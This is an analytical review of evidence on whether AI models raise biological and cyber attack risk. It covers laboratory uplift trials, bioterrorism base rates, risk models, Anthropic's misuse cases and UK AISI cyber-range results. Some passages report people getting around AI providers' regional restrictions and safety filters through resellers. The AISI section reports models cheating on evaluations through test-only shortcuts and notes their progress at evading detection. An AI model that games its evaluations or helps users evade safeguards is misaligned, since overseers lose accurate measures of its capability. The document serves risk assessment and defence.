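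In November 2026, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a reanalysis of the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of which were correct, and had then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 made a choice that could not have worked, and another four chose correctly but used an unsuitable method. The other 29 could have succeeded at the practical part, and 12 of them did. That is a success rate of 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original coding.

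Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit because nobody knows how the other 31 participants would have done with a workable choice. Those who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. If all 31 would have failed even with a workable choice, the practical success rate for the 60 would be 20%.

The reanalysis explains many of the model group's failures, but not why that group did no better than the internet group, whose notebooks it did not cover. It does suggest how much difference better advice could make. If all 60 had made a workable choice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people in the model group would have completed DNA assembly, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This is the most optimistic assumption for the models, and it applies to only one task.

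Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models were much less reliable when a participant wrote a poor prompt. The researchers conclude that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. Nobody tested the improved advice in a laboratory, so this is evidence only about the advice. Still, it predicts a change in this trial's results better than a general biology benchmark would, because it concerns errors that stopped participants. As of that November, the researchers still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

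### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to handle a delicate sample or recognise that an experiment is going wrong. Some people thought the trial confirmed that novices fail without tacit knowledge, however good their written instructions are. Others thought the 2025 models were not good enough.

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, takes the first view, arguing that a protocol can be correct and still fail because a novice cannot turn it into the right sequence of small actions. Some of what participants reported fits this. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone demonstrate a technique may teach it better than text. Over the eight weeks,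 participants with AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Experienced scientists may face a similar limit. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the commentary's title refers to. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with the model and three without it had succeeded. Chance alone would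 produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in four. Staff experts also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what novices can do unaided.

The pilot's observations are more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Using o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. The Los Alamos researchers conclude that such studies should focus on how people get stuck rather than on statistical significance. That makes sense for a study of ten people, but a risk estimate also requires the size of the effect, which detailed observation can't supply. The researchers also recommend letting participants attempt each part of a procedure even after failing an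 earlier one. In the Active Site trial, people who never succeeded at cell culture could not attempt virus production, so nobody knows how they would have done.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people assume. They say the term combines skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. In their view, the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, so laboratory inexperience offers little lasting protection.

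They cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year, as evidence that these skills are within reach of fairly ordinary people. But most of those students presumably had teachers and working laboratories, so the figures are weaker evidence that someone could learn the skills alone.

The trial gives each side some support. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a model. This result favours Jia and colleagues, and so does the finding that nearly half of those who requested materials for DNA assembly made their mistake at a computer. But 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice still failed, and fewer than one participant in five produced the virus, so practical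 skill was clearly a barrier for many people over eight weeks.

The central disagreement is whether the easiest dangerous route needs expert judgement or only basic skills and patience. The trial cannot settle this, because its participants worked on separate, simplified tasks with a harmless virus.

### What the trial supplied and withheld

The trial differed from a real attempt in ways that affect both how often novices succeed and how much a model improves their chances. A condition that helps novices equally with or without the model makes them look more capable but does not necessarily make the model look more useful.

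| Condition in the trial | Effect on success rates | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped laboratory and materials | Raises both groups | Unclear |
| No secrecy or risk of arrest | Raises both groups | Unclear |
| Separate, simplified tasks | Raises both groups | Unclear |
| Safety filters switched off | Raises the model group | Raises it |
| No teacher or human advice | Lowers both groups | Probably raises it |
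| Only 156 hours of work | Lowers both groups | Unclear |
| Little practice at using models | Lowers the model group | Lowers it |

The laboratory and materials probably matter most. A real attacker would have to obtain them without attracting attention, and then combine the tasks into one working process. The trial's completion rates therefore overstate how often similar novices would succeed at a whole project in the same time. But a model might also help with buying and setting up equipment, and the trial could not detect uplift from that help.

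Participants could not get human advice, which favored the models in the comparison. Outside the trial, people can ask on a forum or find a teacher, so a model adds less. In that respect the trial probably overstates uplift for people with good access to human help, though its estimate may be about right for someone working alone in secret.

With another eight weeks, more members of the model group might have finished, because the group was further along. But the internet group might also have caught up, in which case the models would have saved time without changing who eventually succeeded.

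The trial may also understate uplift because of how participants used the models. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process). Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, but this comparison is weak evidence because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

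### Forecasts made before the results

Most specialists had expected the models to help much more than they did. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

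Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The virologists may have underestimated how hard the work is for someone without their training, although 17 people is a small sample. The benchmark results available at the time also suggested a large effect. In the later study of tests on paper, novices using models had roughly four times the odds of a correct answer.

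The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, deliberately or by accident, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues then considered a stronger result. If a repeat trial found that 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group finished, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, roughly double. It makes sense that the estimated risk rose by less than the fivefold difference in laboratory success, because novices are only one possible source of an outbreak and completing these tasks is only part of what an attack requires.

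The median forecast was that 7% of the model group would finish in an actual repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters did not have the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect a higher figure.

### Running trials often enough to be useful

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, drew five lessons from it in an essay for the evaluation group METR. The first is about timing. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used at each release are still a good guide. This would work only where a developer can strengthen safeguards after release, so it would be much less useful for a model that anyone can download and keep.

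The second lesson is that skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year of concentrated work. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to the same trial is fairly cheap.

Righetti's third lesson is that this trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice using AI to do laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps expert teams create something new would be considerably harder because experts are difficult to recruit, there is no established procedure to measure success against, and the research itself could be dangerous. He wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

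His fourth point is that a trial measures a model and its users together, so it can understate what the same model will contribute once people learn to use it or build better tools around it. He leaves open whether trials overstate or understate real effects overall, and advises policymakers to consider trial results alongside other evidence.

The fifth lesson is that AI companies should build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Safeguards can take months to develop, and if a company waits for a trial to find a large effect, people may already be using the model that produced the effect.

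## How rare biological attacks are, and what flagged accounts can show

Uplift trials recruit people and assign them tasks, so they can't show how many people would attempt an attack on their own. That base rate is needed to estimate how many attacks an uplift would lead to. Evidence about attempts comes mainly from past attacks and, since September 2026, from what one AI company has found people doing with its models.

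### Few attacks and few deaths

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a database of events involving people or groups who acted independently of any state. The database lists 565 events between 1990 and 2020, of which 123 involved biological agents, about four a year. Those 123 events killed 19 people and injured 59, while chemical agents killed 965 people. More than half of the biological events involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

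Other counts are lower. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or one a year. Only the 2001 letter attacks in the United States caused any deaths, killing five people. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. The totals differ largely because the sources define an event differently. The database that Tin and colleagues used includes plans and threats but leaves out crimes with no ideological motive. By any of these counts, attacks have been rare and have killed few people.

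The database draws only on public sources, so it also misses attempts that nobody reported and foiled plots that police may have kept quiet. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the example of one toxin. Public sources list about eight US incidents involving it this century, roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record understates interest in that toxin at least thirtyfold.

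Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. We can roughly estimate that bound for attacks that start an epidemic. If the yearly chance of such an attack were 6%, 50 years without one would happen less than 5% of the time, so a 50-year record with no attacks would be good evidence that the chance was lower. But the same record would occur 61% of the time if the yearly chance were 1%, and 93% of the time if it were 0.15%, so it would barely help distinguish between those two rates, even though one is nearly seven times the other.

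The absence of a deliberate epidemic is even weaker evidence about the risk since chatbots became widely available. If AI had raised the yearly chance of such an epidemic to 10%, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of four years passing without one.

Average deaths per attack are also a poor guide, because most of the expected harm may come from a kind of event that has never happened. The database averages 0.15 deaths per biological event, but one epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cause more than five thousand times as many deaths as all 123 events combined.

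### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

When past events are this scarce, one alternative is to reason from who could carry out an attack. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model in which actors' power, roughly their skill and resources, follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. To cause a release, an actor must pass a series of steps, and the chance of passing each one rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

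In this model, if an attack occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous, because differences at each step compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one well-funded laboratory has a 90% chance of passing each step and a thousand individuals each have a 30% chance. With ten steps, the laboratory has a 35% chance of success, while the thousand individuals together would average 0.006 successes. With four steps, the laboratory's chance rises to 66%, but the individuals would average about eight successes.

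Sandberg and Nelson also conclude from their model that as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become a likelier source of an attack than stronger ones. An AI model that completed several steps for anyone who asked would have much the same effect. If the steps differ in difficulty, though, the hardest one holds people back the most.

This argument about proportions rests on assumed curves rather than data about attacks. It concerns who would likely be responsible if an attack happened, not how likely an attack is. The invented example also assumes that everybody attempts an attack.

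### Turning a trial result into a yearly risk

Righetti puts numbers on each stage, including the wish to try. He considers one threat model, in which one to five people make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He then asks how the risk would change if a trial found a large uplift, with AI enabling an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a known virus in a laboratory, and also helping them write attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory.

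His central estimates are below. Arrows show what changes in the hypothetical.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

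Righetti also assumes that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. After simulating the range of uncertainty, he puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without the uplift (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

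Multiplying the central estimates gives slightly different totals, 0.17% and 1.4%, but shows where the increase comes from. Biology PhDs account for about 70% of expected attacks without the uplift, but with it science and engineering graduates account for over 60%, because there are so many of them. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts the same change when a task gets easier.

A large part of the estimated increase comes from a judgement about motivation that no laboratory trial could test. Righetti doubles the share of non-PhDs who would try, presumably because people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. Without that doubling, the second total would be about 0.8% instead of 1.4%.

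Righetti calls the share of people who would attempt a biological attack especially difficult to estimate. In a review of past cases, he found about two in 30 years in which someone might plausibly have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He got a rate about ten times higher by comparing such attacks with attempts to assassinate US presidents. The experts and forecasters he surveyed gave answers that spanned several orders of magnitude. His range for PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million.

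If the true rate were a tenth of his estimate in every group, both yearly risks would fall to about a tenth, but the ratio between them would stay the same. His finding that the risk rises about sevenfold is therefore more reliable than either percentage, provided he is right about how the groups' rates compare.

People also differ in how long they would keep trying. Righetti estimates, from terrorist case studies and a survey, that of those willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. But the surveyed forecasters thought that most successes among science and engineering graduates would come from people who kept going for at least a year. A model would raise the overall success rate much only if it sped up the much larger group who would give up within three to six months.

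Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were a little lower than his, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is some evidence that his figures are not outliers, but it is weaker than independent estimates would have been because the reviewers had seen his analysis before they answered.

The hypothetical uplift is also above the upper end of the 95% interval from the 2025 laboratory trial. Righetti's 1.0% is a conditional estimate, not an estimate of the present risk.

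Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, apply the same approach to malicious programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. They asked experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the rare software exploits that such a worm needs. Under that assumption, according to GovAI, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The survey was a small pilot, but its estimates have a firmer basis than those for epidemics because destructive worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya have already happened.

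### Whether people would try if they could

All these estimates rely partly on the past, and AI may change the conditions that kept attacks rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* includes the objection that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. If so, the historical rate reflects how hard attacks have been, and attacks will become more common as they get easier.

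The alternative explanation is that few people want to cause this kind of harm. Righetti collects evidence for both views. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and those who do have easier methods. An epidemic would also kill people on the attacker's own side, and al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. But some doomsday cults and online communities have accepted or welcomed indiscriminate death, and people who act alone have fewer allies to protect. Motives also become more and less common over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

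The record modestly supports the idea that people want biological weapons more often than they can use them, since it contains many plans and threats but few casualties. It provides much weaker support for the idea that people secretly want to cause epidemics, because so many of the events involved toxins. Neither explanation is settled, so a risk estimate should show results under both.

Righetti's estimate excludes states and terrorist groups, so it covers at best part of the total biological risk. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (a co-author of the 2020 model), who complain that AI companies focus too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". They argue that this focus leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined.

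### The sceptical case and what followed

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make the best-known sceptical case. They reviewed the public evidence on language models and specialised AI tools for biology, and concluded that those available at the time posed no immediate risk. The studies comparing language models with the internet had found no clear uplift, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment connecting better information to the later, physical stages of an attack. They asked researchers to analyse the whole chain instead of only testing models' biological knowledge.

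Peppin and colleagues were right to make their request, and Righetti's model is one attempt to meet it. Their conclusion about uplift went somewhat further than the evidence allowed, because the early trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect. But they also warned that dismissing the possibility of future risk "would be irresponsible", which people who cite the paper as a debunking tend to leave out.

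The evidence on capability then changed quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its "high risk" level for biology. The following month, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because its planning trial with Claude Opus 4 showed a 2.53-fold gain in scores. Anthropic had said its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but by September 2026 it was saying it could no longer give that assurance.

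Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success is evidence that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work. But one success doesn't show how many others failed, and chemistry may be a poor guide to growing a virus.

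Expert opinion has moved towards concern as well. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. This figure reflects what experts believe, and it does not separate those who think AI already raises the risk from those who expect it to do so soon.

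The sceptics' claims about what models can do have held up poorly, but their claims about the other steps between capability and harm have held up better. The laboratory trial found no significant gain in completed work, and there is still no public evidence that AI has increased the number of people who attempt attacks.

### Five disrupted cases and a 30-day search

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

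The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic's investigators traced it to an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

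In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on stronger models had confined the work to some of Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. A third researcher, one of more than a dozen customers of a reseller, got a complete grant application from a much stronger model, Opus 5, in about an hour. The last two cases involved state-supported research with possible medical uses. Anthropic's filters mostly let that work through, as intended, because the company had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. One of these researchers asked Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague.

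The cases are direct evidence about access. People repeatedly got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and filters limited what some of them received. The cases also provide some evidence of useful help, ranging from editing to drafting a whole research proposal. They do not show that anyone made a weapon or meant to, and Anthropic says they are not evidence of imminent threats.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse, though Anthropic did not say how many. These results are not evidence about lone individuals, who are the subject of Righetti's estimate. They also cannot provide a base rate for attempted attacks, because none of the efforts is known to have been one.

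Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active programme. Researchers who hide their identity could be doing secret weapons work, or they could want the best available tools and live in a country without access to them. A link to a military institute is ambiguous too, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

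Anthropic points out that thousands of scientists worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, and that most believed their research was basic or defensive. A researcher can therefore sincerely mean well and still be working for a weapons programme. A false address doesn't prove that such a programme exists, either. Koblentz's kind of evidence, about the institution and the state behind it, could show whether there is one, but a chat log contains little of it.

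### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Malicious users are hard to single out when they are very rare, even with an excellent filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million users and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Not malicious | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

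About 1% of the flagged users are malicious. Catching the one remaining malicious user would hardly change that share, because almost all of the flagged users are innocent. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the filter would have to cut its false alarms about a hundredfold.

Real attackers may be much rarer than this. The highest central rate in Righetti's model is 0.3 people per million. If that share of users were malicious, the service would have three of them among roughly 10,000 flagged users. His rate describes attempts to start an epidemic, and many other kinds of misuse are more common, so his attackers and the service's malicious users are not the same population. But the comparison gives a sense of how hard it is to find attackers among flagged users.

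The number of flags is also a poor measure of the threat. If the number of malicious users doubled from 100 to 200, total flags would rise by about 1%, which a small change in the filter or in ordinary users' habits could easily hide. If every malicious user left, the service would still flag about 10,000 people.

A second check can help a great deal if it uses different information. Suppose investigators examine every flagged account, correctly keep 90% of the malicious ones and clear 99% of the rest. That would leave about 89 malicious users and 100 innocent ones, so nearly half would be malicious. But if the investigators looked only at the same messages, they would tend to repeat the filter's mistakes, because legitimate research on a dangerous disease can look suspicious to both. Anthropic has similarly concluded from its own cases that filters alone cannot identify a user's intent in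 highly technical work, and it wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has verified.

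## Simulated network attacks at the UK AI Security Institute

Researchers can ethically test only harmless pieces of a biological attack, but they can test a whole cyberattack, because a model can attack a simulated computer network from start to finish without harming anyone. Much of the public evidence on cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023.

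These tests measure end-to-end success directly, but every simulation starts and stops somewhere, and several stages of a real attack fall outside it.

### From puzzles to whole networks

AISI's earlier tests relied heavily on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to reach a hidden piece of data. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk by institute staff, explains that these puzzles were appealing because a computer can grade them and public ones come with solving times from past competitors. But competitors also post their solutions online, so a model may have seen the answers in training. AISI also commissioned its own puzzles, on the assumption that it understood the risks it wanted to test better than competition organisers did.

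The puzzles range from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that typically require more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level puzzles. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Even an expert-level puzzle tests one skill at a time. A real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that could do each step separately might still lose track of its plan or fail to recover from a mistake. AISI built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test for this. The first, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. Its attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20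 hours to complete it. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment.

### From three runs in ten to twelve in twelve

The completion rates below all come from AISI's tests in 2026.

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
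| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, which implies that the seven failed runs averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

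A small gain in reliability has a large effect over a chain this long. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 32 steps were equally hard and that failing any of them ended the run. A model that passed each step 96.3% of the time would finish three runs in ten, and one that passed each step 98.4% of the time would finish six in ten. That difference of two percentage points would barely show up in a test of single steps.

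AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much almost one time in five, with only ten runs each. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the model had improved, because no model had finished that range before. The earlier version had got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 completed one more run in May than in the April results that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes, a difference that could easily be chance.

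By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The range was becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

AISI intended its newest range, Zero Energy, to stay hard for longer. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI had planted a route for attackers to find in The Last Ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI planted none in the new range, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

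The first time AISI used Zero Energy, both Astra models solved it in every run that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is much firmer evidence than three in ten. The 95% interval for the true success rate on this range starts at about 74%. Because every run succeeded, any further improvement on this range can only appear as lower time or cost. Progress may also have been more gradual than the jump from no successes to success in every run suggests, because AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

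### How the computing budget changes the score

Every test stops a model after it has used a certain amount of computing, usually counted in tokens. Until late 2025 this limit rarely mattered, because models tended to get stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the limit now matters more. Working with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills, AISI set the limit far higher than usual, and newer models kept solving more puzzles as they used more tokens.

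The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million would conclude that the model could rarely do the task.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's puzzles only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Most criminals could afford such budgets. Puzzle runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

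Beyond a certain point, larger budgets mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong, so AISI and Irregular look at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises. An attacker who pays for many attempts and needs only one to work would presumably care more about this figure than about the success rate.

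The token budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. AISI tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

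All of those estimates used the small token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, raising the budget to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so each doubling took about five-eighths as long. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so tests with a small budget understate their abilities more.

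The longest horizons are the least certain. In May, AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12, so a horizon of 14 hours probably relies on extrapolation. AISI had also timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others. The evidence for rapid growth is stronger. The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests on software tasks.

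The horizon is measured on puzzles, though, so a model whose horizon has doubled is not necessarily twice as likely to get through a company's network.

### What the simulations leave out

AISI tests models with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, so its results do not show what a member of the public could get the same models to do. For models that people can reach only through a company's service, the results probably overstate the risk. The difference matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. If that gap holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. However, AISI warns that its results do not predict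 whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also begin after the attacker has got into the network. Zero Energy was meant to be harder in this respect, but a mistake in AISI's setup gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login details, but AISI treats them as having started with a foothold. In the next version, AISI will test starts from outside and inside the network separately. Until then, none of its range results shows how often a model can break in from outside, which could be the limiting step in a real attack.

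The most important omission is probably an active defence. AISI's first ranges had no defenders and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but still no security team watching and responding. A model can therefore spend 15 hours trying things in easily detectable ways, which might get it thrown out of a well-run company's network.

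Even a small chance of detection at each step can greatly reduce how often a long attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security team has a 5% chance of catching and removing an intruder at each step of a 32-step attack. A model that would otherwise finish every run would then finish only about one in five. But if the team tends to miss the same quiet behaviour at every step, a stealthy model would do much better than this calculation predicts.

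Some evidence suggests that models are improving faster at attacking than at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. If this also holds for longer attacks, scores on undefended ranges overstate how quickly the risk to well-defended networks is growing.

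Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that the same model succeeded in every attempt at a range with many standard protections. The two organisations may mean different things by a hardened target, and AISI's accidental head start may have helped the model. Their results are hard to reconcile unless both run the same test.

The ranges don't measure damage either. Each test ends when the model reaches its goal, so it doesn't show whether the model could keep its access or use it to cause serious harm. Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. AISI points out that a smaller network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

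Cheating can also make the results inaccurate. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model reaches the answer by a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score overstates what it could do elsewhere. But some shortcuts that look like cheating to a tester would also work in a real attack.

### Why the scores may still be too low

Token limits lower the scores, and so do other features of the tests. AISI runs its puzzles with fairly simple software around the model, partly so that it can compare results over the years, and it did no special tuning for the open-weight models. A criminal group focused on one kind of target could spend months improving its prompts and tools. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better on its ranges if given more than the 100 million tokens allowed, and it describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not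 a ceiling".

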